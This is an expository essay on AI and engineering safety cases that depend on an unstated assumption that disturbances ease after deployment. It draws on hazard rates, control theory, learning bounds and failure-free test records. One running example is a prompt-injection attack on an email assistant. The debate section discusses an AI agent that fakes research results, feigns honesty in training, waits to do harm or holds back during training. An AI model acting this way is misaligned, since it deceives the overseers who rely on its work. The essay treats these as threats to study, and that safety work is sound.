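# Safety arguments that assume conditions grow calmer after deployment

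## What a safety argument assumes about the future

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the method to industries in which one failure can kill many people. The British nuclear industry adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters in the late 1980s. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it. Habli and colleagues concede that support for safety cases rests more on their seeming sensible than on firm evidence that they work, and that they can become mere paperwork.

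AI developers have been borrowing the method since about 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for training runs. One popular proposal would halt a company's development until outside auditors find its safety case convincing. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

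Developers collect most of the evidence for a safety case before launch, but its conclusion concerns the months or years afterward. Every safety case therefore needs some premise about conditions in that period. One such premise is the assumption of calm, which holds that disturbances, novelty or attack pressure will decrease after launch. A disturbance is any outside influence that pushes a system away from its intended behaviour, and novelty means situations of a kind that did not occur in training, testing or earlier operation. Some safety arguments don't hold without the assumption of calm, and often nobody has written it down.

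### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches internal files and sends replies. The company's main worry is that a stranger will hide instructions in an email, and that the assistant will follow them and send out confidential records.

The company's safety case opens with the claim that the chance of such a leak is below 3% over the ten years the company plans to use the assistant. The evidence is a set of test results and the company's mail logs. Before launch, testers sent the assistant 200,000 hostile emails and 20 of them worked, which is one in 10,000. The logs record about 100 hostile emails a year. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Its first step is to multiply 100 emails a year by the one in 10,000 chance that each succeeds, which gives a risk of about 1% a year. This division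 into claim, argument and evidence is common, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base their whole classification of AI safety cases on it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

The deployment environment is everything outside the system that affects its safety in use: users, attackers, inputs, connected tools and the stakes of its decisions. The UK defence standard that Habli and colleagues quote calls for safety in "a specific operating environment", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes this as one of its four components, called scope. A developer who follows that paper describes the system and its setting, lists which later changes the case covers, and states the assumptions, including how long the case is supposed to hold.

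In practice, some assumptions stay out of the document because everyone involved takes them for granted. In *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023) give the example of the Patriot missile battery that missed an incoming missile in 1991, with fatal results, after a small timing error had built up. In hindsight, they suggest, the design depended on crews restarting the system often, or on missiles staying below a certain speed. They also point out that anyone who writes a constant into program code assumes that the value is right and, less obviously, that it will stay the same. This also applies to fixed numbers in safety cases, such as the 100 emails and the one in 10,000 in the assistant's safety case. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) uses the name "Horning syndrome" for a designer's failure to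 consider that the physical environment may change.

Complying with a standard doesn't remove the problem, because the people who wrote the standard also made assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of safety functions, which people writing standards could once assume were fairly simple. An auditor can check off every document the standard requires without noticing that this is no longer true.

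A mathematical proof of safety still depends on assumptions about future conditions. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) recalls work at Bell Labs on keeping the clocks of a telephone network in step. The proof showed that, under the model's hypotheses, the clocks would converge or their error would stay bounded. Whether that guarantee applied to an actual network depended on the network's delays, its layout and the accuracy of its equipment. If those drift outside the range the model assumes, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to that network.

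### Four assumptions about the environment

A developer can assume more or less about the years after launch, and it helps to keep four possibilities apart.

In an environment that calms down, disturbances become fewer or weaker over time. For the email assistant, this would mean fewer hostile messages, perhaps because attackers lose interest, or fewer strange messages that confuse it, because it has already encountered most kinds.

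A stationary environment is one whose probabilities do not change over time. In such an environment, a deployed system receives roughly as many hostile emails in its tenth year as in its first, and they are about as clever. Individual weeks can still be terrible, but they do not become more or less common.

A bounded environment may change in any way at all, so long as it stays under a fixed ceiling. Hostile emails might jump from 100 a year to 200 and back, or attackers might time them for the worst moment, but there are never more than 200 and never any cleverer than the testers' best. An environment that may change arbitrarily has no ceiling. There the company can't get anywhere by counting emails, and needs a reason for safety that holds whatever arrives. It could, for instance, remove the assistant's ability to send anything outside the company. (Even then it has to assume that nobody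 in the IT department gives the ability back.)

Stationarity is a weaker assumption than calm because it doesn't require the world to improve, so a proof that assumes a stationary environment doesn't necessarily assume calm. The two are easy to confuse because both let a developer apply a test result to the future. In a stationary environment, however, the assistant has to withstand the same pressure year after year, and its risks keep adding up. The assumption of stationarity may still be wrong, and much of the trouble with attackers is that they don't behave like a stationary process.

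Much of the published work on AI safety cases assumes only that the conditions for safety will persist or that change will stay within a bound. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties each case to a "deployment window", the period during which the system operates in its stated setting. Regulators would have to reassess the system before anyone extended the window. Within it, an argument from good behaviour needs the explicit premise that the behaviour will continue. An inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, needs the premise that the system will stay incapable even as it learns or as people modify it. Neither premise requires conditions to ease. For arguments that rely on control measures, the paper assumes that some users and models will pursue the best strategy available to them, which is close to a worst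 case. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues assumes that capabilities will grow, so it includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in the software and prompts around the model, plus some additional training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

The weaker premises can fail too. Clymer and colleagues note that users may collectively put more effort into breaking a system than its evaluators did, which would make the environment harsher than the test from the first day. Few developers would find out about this. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that most AI safety claims are, appropriately, conditional, but that at most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases more broadly for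 arguing from what a developer finds at deployment, whereas other industries build the case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning.

### Hazard and survival

How much hangs on the choice between these assumptions is a matter of arithmetic. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of a serious failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cut the future into short steps of length dt. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − h(t)dt, the chance of getting through all of them is the product, and as the steps shrink the product becomes the survival probability

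S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The chance of a failure by time t, 1 − S(t), depends only on the total hazard up to that time, which is the integral of the hazard rate. If that total stays finite however long the system runs, the lifetime chance of failure stays below one; otherwise, failure is eventually certain.

Take a hazard that starts at 1% a year, as the assistant's does, and changes once a year.

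| Hazard after the first year | Hazard in year ten | Chance of failure within ten years | Chance of failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 0.002% a year | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Stays constant | 1% a year | 9.5% | 100% |
| Grows by half each year | 38% a year | 68% | 100% |

All three rows are the same for the first year, so a test limited to that year can't distinguish between them. An upper bound on the hazard gives an intermediate result. If the hazard varies but never exceeds 2% a year, the chance of failure over ten years is at most about 18%.

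A safety claim with no end date therefore assumes that the hazard falls, apart from brief spikes, and falls fast enough for its total over all time to be finite. A hazard of 1% per year divided by (1 + t), with t in years, falls forever, but its total is infinite. This case matters little in practice, because the total grows so slowly that the chance of failure reaches one half only after some 10³⁰ years. A claim about ten years depends on the total hazard over those ten years.

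The hazard can also dwindle without the environment growing calmer, if the defence improves. The assistant's hazard is the number of hostile emails that arrive multiplied by the fraction that succeed, and the company can lower that fraction on its own. A safety argument assumes calm only if it assumes that fewer hostile emails will arrive or that attackers will try less hard.

It also matters whether a developer sets the risk limit per year or for the whole deployment. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a yearly limit with a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues set a limit for the whole deployment window, for example 0.1%. A system with a constant hazard of 0.01% a year just meets that 0.1% limit over ten years. If the hazard starts at 0.01% and grows by half each year, the ten-year risk is 1.1%, eleven times the limit.

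If the hazard is constant, a system that has survived so far faces the same risk next year as a new one, and it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. At 1% a year, the half-life is 69 years. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to AI agents working on long tasks, measuring each task's length by the minutes a human would need to complete it. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each of those minutes, doubling the length of the task squares the agent's chance of success.

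A failure rate can fall even if conditions have not eased, because the most exposed cases tend to fail first. Suppose half of all companies with such an assistant face a constant hazard of 20% a year and the other half a constant 1%. The average hazard starts at 10.5%. After ten years most of the badly exposed companies have had a leak, and the average hazard among companies without one has fallen to 3.5%, although no company has become safer. Ord noted the same effect for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when an agent's success rate declines gently enough with task length, the standard curve for that rate is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish these possibilities, given some further assumptions.

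### A test for a hidden assumption of calm

Harel and colleagues propose finding hidden assumptions by asking questions that challenge them. This approach works for the assumption that conditions will grow calmer. A reviewer can list the premises the developer has stated, including any about planned improvements to the defence. The reviewer then checks whether the conclusion still follows if the disturbance stays at the level at which the developer gathered the evidence, and then whether it follows if the disturbance grows.

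If the conclusion fails under constant disturbance, the argument depends on conditions getting easier, and unless a stated premise covers that, the assumption of calm is hidden. If the conclusion holds under constant disturbance but fails when disturbance grows, the argument relies on stationarity or on a bound, and the next question is how much growth it can tolerate. Failing under growth doesn't discredit the argument, since hardly any defence withstands unlimited growth. The test also can't show whether a missing premise is true. Conditions do sometimes calm down, and an author who assumed so without saying it may have been lucky or may have had reason to expect it.

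The company behind the email assistant claims that the chance of a leak over ten years is below 3%. If hostile email stays at 100 a year and one in 10,000 gets through, the chance is 9.5%. The claim would hold if hostile email halved every year, which gives 2%, but nothing in the safety case provides for that. If hostile email grew by half each year, the chance would be 68%. The mismatch between the yearly figure and the ten-year claim is easier to miss in a long document that puts them in different chapters.

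*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes among its examples of flawed arguments one that relies on a small drone's last 100 uneventful flights. The company would be making the same kind of argument if it pointed to a first year without leaks. It has three better options. It could commit to a stronger filter and show evidence for it, but even if attacks stayed constant, only about one in 33,000 hostile emails could succeed on average over the decade. It could raise the claimed figure to 10%, which would just hold if attacks stayed constant but would fail if they grew by 2% a year. Or it could keep the 3% figure and give the claim a validity limit, a date after which it no longer holds without review. If the risk of a leak stayed at 1% a year, that date would come after three years.

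## Proofs that need disturbances to fade or novelty to run out

A reviewer can test a mathematical proof the same way, by holding the disturbance constant, then letting it grow, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Proofs should be easy to test because mathematicians write down their premises. But people tend to omit those premises later, when they reduce a theorem to a word like "stable" or "converges" in a safety case.

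### How far a disturbance can push a system

Control theory is the mathematics behind thermostats, autopilots and other devices that keep some quantity near a target. Let x(t) be the distance from the target at time t, and d(t) the disturbance at that moment. Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if, for every starting point and every disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|).

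Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* explains the formula as the sum of two effects. The β term is the remaining effect of the initial deviation |x(0)|. It is larger when |x(0)| is larger, and it shrinks to zero over time. The γ term is the effect of the disturbance. The function γ, known as the gain, converts sup|d|, the greatest size the disturbance has reached between time 0 and time t, into a deviation. The gain is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with sup|d|.

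A simple example is x′ = −x + d(t), where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Picture a room that is x degrees warmer than its thermostat's setting. The term −x is the cooling, which works harder the warmer the room gets, and d(t) is heat coming in through the windows. The solution is

x(t) = e^(−t) x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) d(s) ds.

The integral adds up all the heat that has come in, giving older heat less weight. The weights sum to 1 − e^(−t), which is below one, so the integral can't exceed the largest disturbance so far. This proves the inequality for this room, with β = e^(−t)|x(0)| and γ(r) = r. Suppose the room starts 10 degrees too warm.

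| Disturbance d(t) | Deviation x(t) | At t = 10 | At t = 100 | Upper bound at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading: e^(−t/2) | 2e^(−t/2) + 8e^(−t) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Constant: 1 | 1 + 9e^(−t) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Growing: t | t − 1 + 11e^(−t) | 9.00 | 99.00 | 100 |

The theorem is correct in every row, but the room returns to its setting only if the heat fades. Under constant heat, the room stays one degree too warm, and under growing heat, the deviation grows without limit. Summarizing the theorem as "stable systems recover" therefore adds an assumption that disturbances fade.

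It's an easy slip, because input-to-state stable systems do recover once they are left alone. If d is zero, only the β term remains, and it vanishes. The system also recovers if the disturbance merely fades. To see this, restart the clock at some late moment, so that sup|d| covers only the small disturbances still to come. (Without the restart, the bound for the fading disturbance stays at 1 forever, since it keeps counting the heat of the first moment.)

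A safety case usually depends on a limit that x must not cross. Suppose the room holds equipment that fails at 20 degrees above the setting. If the disturbance never exceeds 19, the theorem guarantees permanent safety once the effect of the warm start has worn off, even if the disturbance never fades. If the disturbance grows as in the last row, the bound reaches 20 at about t = 20 and the room itself does at t = 21, so the theorem supports a safety claim that holds until just before t = 20. In both cases the engineer needs a numerical value for the gain. Sontag points out that work in this branch of theory mostly addresses whether a suitable gain exists and leaves its value open. Knowing only that a gain exists isn't enough to show that the equipment survives. The disturbance must also come from outside the system. If the system's own behaviour feeds it, engineers need a further condition,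 such as the one in the small-gain theorem.

Some systems have only a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability, whose bound depends on the accumulated disturbance, ∫γ(|d|), instead of the peak disturbance. Sontag's example is x′ = −arctan x + d. The restoring pull, arctan x, stays below π/2, or about 1.57, so a constant disturbance of 1 leaves x at about 1.56, while a constant disturbance of 2 drives x to infinity. The accumulated disturbance is infinite in both cases, so the bound alone can't distinguish them. It gives a permanent limit on x only if the disturbance fades fast enough for its accumulated total to stay finite, which is the same condition that a safety claim with no end date places on the hazard rate.

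Sontag describes a robot arm with a standard controller that reliably moves it to any fixed position. However, some target movements of limited size set up a resonance that destabilises the arm, which tests with stationary targets would never reveal.

### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, which is useful when nobody has an accurate model of the machine it controls. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several such designs stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, then showed that the designs could fail under a disturbance of any size if it lasted long enough. The proofs had left out unmeasured disturbances and the fast vibrations that every physical machine has and no model fully captures.

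The failure comes from how these controllers learn. The controller repeatedly multiplies its current error by a measured signal and adds the result to a setting. Suppose a disturbance puts the same oscillation into both, so that the error is a·sin(ωt + φ) and the signal is b + c·sin(ωt). The oscillating parts of the product cancel out over time, but its average is ½ac·cos φ, so after time t the setting has moved by about ½ac·cos(φ)·t. This drift is slow but always in the same direction, and eventually the setting reaches a value at which the machine becomes unstable.

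In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues commanded a constant output of 2.0 and added a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t). The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the controller lost control. With a constant disturbance, the output stayed settled for a long time before the controller failed in the same way. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that still reaches the output. Making that disturbance ten times smaller therefore delays failure by a factor of a hundred but does not prevent it.

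The conclusion that these systems were stable thus fails under constant disturbance, which shows that it depended on calm conditions. The failure is also a warning against relying on a system's output to monitor it, since the output looked fine while the cause of the failure was building up inside.

When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, the editor noted that it had stirred discussion among specialists for years and appended a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists the next milestones as modified controllers and a proof that they stay within bounds under any bounded disturbance. The field had replaced the assumption that disturbances fade with the assumption that they stay below some limit. Adaptive control is now widely used in industry.

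A common change to the controller, the σ-modification, pulls its settings slowly back toward zero so that the effects of small disturbances can't build up forever. A controller simulated without it in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) performed very well under a persistent disturbance, but its internal settings grew without bound. The σ-modification keeps the settings bounded but leaves some error. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that the bound on this error depends on the quantity the controller doesn't know, so the designer can't calculate the bound in advance.

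Calm conditions can themselves cause a controller's settings to drift. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) describes a controller that damps a vibrating beam. Once it had nearly stopped the vibration, it had little left to learn from except measurement noise. It kept learning anyway, its settings drifted, and the vibration got worse. The paper's remedy is to freeze the settings once a running average of the vibration falls below a threshold, and to resume learning if the vibration returns.

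### A limit on total surprise

Learning theory has its own way of making trouble die out. Here the disturbance may continue, but the learner gets used to it.

One kind of learner predicts what it will observe next, starting from a list of hypotheses about its environment. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that one could number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, with the weights adding up to one. It predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities and shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict well.

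Suppose the true environment, μ, is on the list with weight w. Call the weighted average ξ. Because ξ contains μ with weight w, every sequence of n observations satisfies

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · μ(x₁…xₙ), and therefore ln[μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w).

The logarithm on the left is the learner's total shortfall against somebody who knew μ all along, when each scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. This shortfall is a sum of one term per observation, and averaging it over everything that μ might produce shows that the total expected prediction error is at most ln(1/w) for every n. If w is 2^−100, roughly the weight of a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) On average, the learner can therefore have an expected error of 0.1 nats or more on at most 693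 occasions over an unlimited lifetime.

All of this holds even if the environment keeps changing, for example by following different rules on each day of the week or growing harsher each year, as long as some hypothesis on the list describes how it changes. The learner's surprise then runs out even though the changes continue. If the changes follow no pattern, a true hypothesis has to specify each one, which lowers its weight. When each change takes another 20 bits to describe, it adds about 14 nats to the limit, and the learner keeps being surprised for as long as such changes continue.

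The bound also leaves open when the surprise comes. If a rival hypothesis with nearly all the weight agrees with the truth for a million steps and then confidently predicts the wrong thing, the learner makes no mistakes until then and incurs all 69 nats of surprise at once. The bound doesn't measure harm either. A self-driving car that is badly wrong only once incurs a finite amount of surprise, even if the mistake is about whether a bridge is still standing.

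### An agent that asks before it acts

An agent that acts on its predictions has a further problem, because the bound covers only the consequences of actions it takes. It might stay wrong forever about an action it has never tried, and trying that action could be fatal. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this situation. It would need far too much computing power to run in all but very simple settings.

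The agent has a countable list of world-models and tries to maximise its reward. At each step it takes the world-models in order of current weight, starting with the highest, until they cover a fixed share β of the total, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward across those models and looks for the plan that scores highest. The closer β is to one, the more far-fetched the dangers it takes into account.

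Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, a human or some trusted program, who can choose an action in its place. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

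The main safety theorem applies to any event E that hasn't happened yet, within a broad class that depends on how much computing it takes to recognise E. With high probability, the agent will never, over its whole lifetime, be the one to make E happen for the first time. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary world, μ_E, that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, the agent can't tell the two worlds apart by observation, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the worlds that the agent considers. Any plan that leads straight to E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or, if every option looks that bad, calls the mentor.

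The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of μ_E. Suppose that weight is 2^−120, because it takes 100 bits to describe the true world and 20 more to describe the event. To keep this bound below 1%, the agent must leave out less than one part in 10³⁸ of its beliefs, which would make it extremely timid. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the evidence raises the true world's weight. If that weight reaches one half, the agent can leave out about five parts in a billion and still meet the 1% target.

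The environment in these theorems may depend on the entire history and may be nonstationary. Cohen and Hutter say they want to cover worlds in which an action that was safe when the mentor took it is no longer safe today. The theorems do require the true environment to be on the agent's countable list. Cohen and Hutter call this premise innocuous if the list contains every environment that a computer program could generate, in a suitably broad sense. But for the theorem on unprecedented events, the list contains only world-models below some limit on time and memory. Weighing the whole list generally takes more computing than any single entry, so an environment with an attacker who runs a copy of the agent to find its weak spots may not be on the list. In that case neither theorem applies, and the agent might stop asking for help while the attacks continue.

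The theorem about asking also gives no timetable. It describes what happens in the limit, so a company couldn't use it to decide how many human supervisors it will need next year.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates without using a list of possible worlds. In its model, the agent faces T situations in turn, and the quality of each action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that situation. The overall chance of survival is the product of these chances. The agent can ask for help from a mentor who follows a fixed policy, and it can apply what it learns to similar situations.

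The first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help in only a vanishing share of situations is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This holds even when every situation comes from the same unchanging distribution, so calm conditions don't help.

An example shows why. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen at random, carries no risk, and the other carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million situations learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest, so it picks the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of survival is about one in 77,000.

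The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary learning. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor before taking an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. As T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of situations in which it asks both fall to zero.

Both bounds fall slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation and all unknown constants equal one, the bound on the extra risk drops below 100% only after more than 10⁴¹ steps. Until then, it is uninformative. The bound on the share of situations in which the agent asks takes more than 10⁹⁹ steps to drop below 100%. Real agents might do much better than these worst-case figures, but a safety case couldn't rely on the theorem to show that.

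Novelty matters here in a way it didn't for Cohen and Hutter. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the number of questions the agent asks increases with the distance between the most dissimilar situations it has met. If the agent keeps meeting stranger situations, it may have to keep asking at the same rate. The bound on its extra risk doesn't depend on that distance. So a company that plans to withdraw its supervisors needs novelty to run out, unless it can always supply a mentor some other way. In either case, the proof assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, and the mentor also has to know what to do in the strange situations.

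Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues later extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next, and which must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. They also point out a weakness in many earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about rewards. These guarantees compare the agent with a reference policy that starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that has wrecked everything therefore counts as a success from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and Hutter's separate theorem on unprecedented events partly addresses this weakness.

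### A safety case that relies on constant retraining

If no single mistake can do much damage, an easier way to deal with change is to let the system make mistakes and keep retraining it. Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, argued that under this condition developers needn't worry about a shift between past and future inputs. The system may behave poorly for a while after each shift, but it adapts, and the total harm done in the meantime is small.

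In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a safety case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own research, and they worry that the agent might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. In debate training, one AI system argues for an answer and another looks for flaws in it. A simulated human judge decides the outcome, which determines the systems' rewards.

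The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays the game that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate won't drift above a somewhat higher level, ε.
4. At error rate ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim covers the period after launch and relies on online training, in which the company keeps training the system while using it. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the company retrains the system on the results after every k steps. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a paper, and starts again from a clean copy.

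Buhl and colleagues write that with a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be O(ρk√T). Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of steps before retraining, T is the total number of steps, and O means "up to a constant factor". Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as T grows. Over 1,000,000 steps, the total loss is about 1,000ρk, or about ρk/1,000 per step.

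This formula assumes that several quantities stay constant, though it doesn't assume that the inputs become calmer. One is the damage per decision, ρ. If the company connects the agent to more tools or trusts its papers more, ρ rises, and the loss rises in proportion. The delay k must also stay constant, but because it counts steps, it can increase even if the training schedule doesn't change. If the company retrains every night and staff start using the agent ten times as much, k becomes ten times as large.

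The comparison policy is easier to overlook. Bounds of this type normally measure the loss against one fixed policy, a rule that says what to do in each situation. Suppose the best policy changes every 10,000 steps and the learner starts afresh each time. Each stretch costs √10,000 = 100, and a million steps contain 100 stretches, so √T = 1,000 becomes 100 × 100 = 10,000. The loss is now T/100, which is linear in T. Twice as many steps bring twice the loss, and the average per step no longer shrinks. (Other bounds allow for a limited amount of change in the comparison policy.)

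How much this matters depends on what counts as a change of policy. A fixed policy can treat different inputs differently, so new kinds of questions don't break the bound by themselves. The problem arises when the right response to the same input changes. For example, a research agent might have learned that a software package is safe to install before attackers take it over. The fixed policy "install nothing on the warning list" still works if the agent always sees the latest security warnings, but otherwise no fixed policy works. This resembles the premise that the true environment is on the learner's list, since in both cases the fixed rule has to already cover the change.

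Even with a fixed comparison policy, the loss isn't really sublinear, because debate training leaves an error rate of ε′. Buhl and colleagues give the fuller bound, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), in a footnote. At an error rate of 1%, a million decisions include 10,000 errors, and two million include 20,000. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the fourth claim, that errors at this rate are tolerable.

They support that claim by estimating how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take, and arguing that the agent can't fit that many into one run. If each run has 1,000 actions and 1% of actions are bad, a run contains ten bad actions on average. If errors fall at random and sabotage takes 50, practically no run contains enough. But Buhl and colleagues note that online training, which is supposed to keep the error rate steady, may also make the agent more capable during deployment, so that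 fewer bad actions suffice. If ten were enough, more than half of all runs would contain that many.

Buhl and colleagues say their sketch works only in low-stakes settings, and they expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be used in them. Where a few errors can do great harm, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining comes too late to undo the damage, and a system that had only pretended to be honest during training could wait for a chance to do harm. One idea for such settings is to have the system generate many candidate actions and apply the checks before it carries any out, though they say this wouldn't fully repair the fourth claim. Even for low stakes, they don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines, partly because nobody knows how to verify that a system isn't holding back during training.

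## Predicting safety from a record without failures

Few developers can prove safety with a theorem, but many have a failure-free record, a period of testing or operation in which nobody observed a relevant failure. Such a record supports a numerical claim about safety under the conditions in which the developer collected it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches about 3. By this "rule of three", n trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. For 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is 0.1%.

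Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record without failures would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

A strong safety claim requires a very long record without failures. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a company that wants to claim the same rate for its self-driving car needs 275 million miles without a fatal accident. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If engineers ran ten copies around the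 clock, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear.

All of this assumes that p stays constant. Suppose the 3,000 trials show that the rate is at most 0.1% on launch day, and the true rate then doubles every quarter. After a year, the bound is 1.6%. To show that the rate would be at most 0.1% at the end of that year, the developer would have needed 48,000 failure-free trials.

The record is also weaker evidence if the failure rate grows before launch. If the developer had spread the 3,000 trials evenly over four quarters while the rate doubled each quarter, the bound for the last quarter would be 0.21%, because the earlier trials were easier. The bound on the average rate during testing would still be 0.1%. Butler and Finelli note that when the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

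The trials also have to be independent. If each one closely resembles the last, 3,000 passes may provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can eventually lose confidence as the failure-free record grows, because a very long run of passes may only mean that the tests kept repeating each other. This does not happen if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults at all.

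### Proven in use

Engineers who want to reuse a component often argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that it has worked elsewhere for years and will therefore work here. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out the conditions for this argument. Software follows fixed rules, so its failures look random only because its inputs are. The process that triggers the failures must be stationary, the old and new environments must be similar, and users must have recorded every failure. A component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, even the lowest safety level requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, this implies a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours.

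Schäbe and Braband illustrate the requirements with two disasters. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours before the first incident, a sixth of what the standard would require. One of the faults appeared only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to work that fast, so the software's failure rate rose as they became more skilled.

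The second case is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband report that the software had flown 116 times without an error, which would put its chance of failure below 2.6% per flight. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed the main and backup computers. Since the normal flight path triggered the fault, the chance of failure on Ariane 5 was close to 100%.

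These requirements are awkward for machine learning. As *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out, IEC 61508 requires a long history with unchanged software, for example a year or more, which can keep developers from improving a system by retraining it. The debate-based safety case from the UK AI Security Institute relies on frequent retraining, so it could hardly use a proven-in-use argument, because each retrained system would have to start a new record.

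### Models in which software improves

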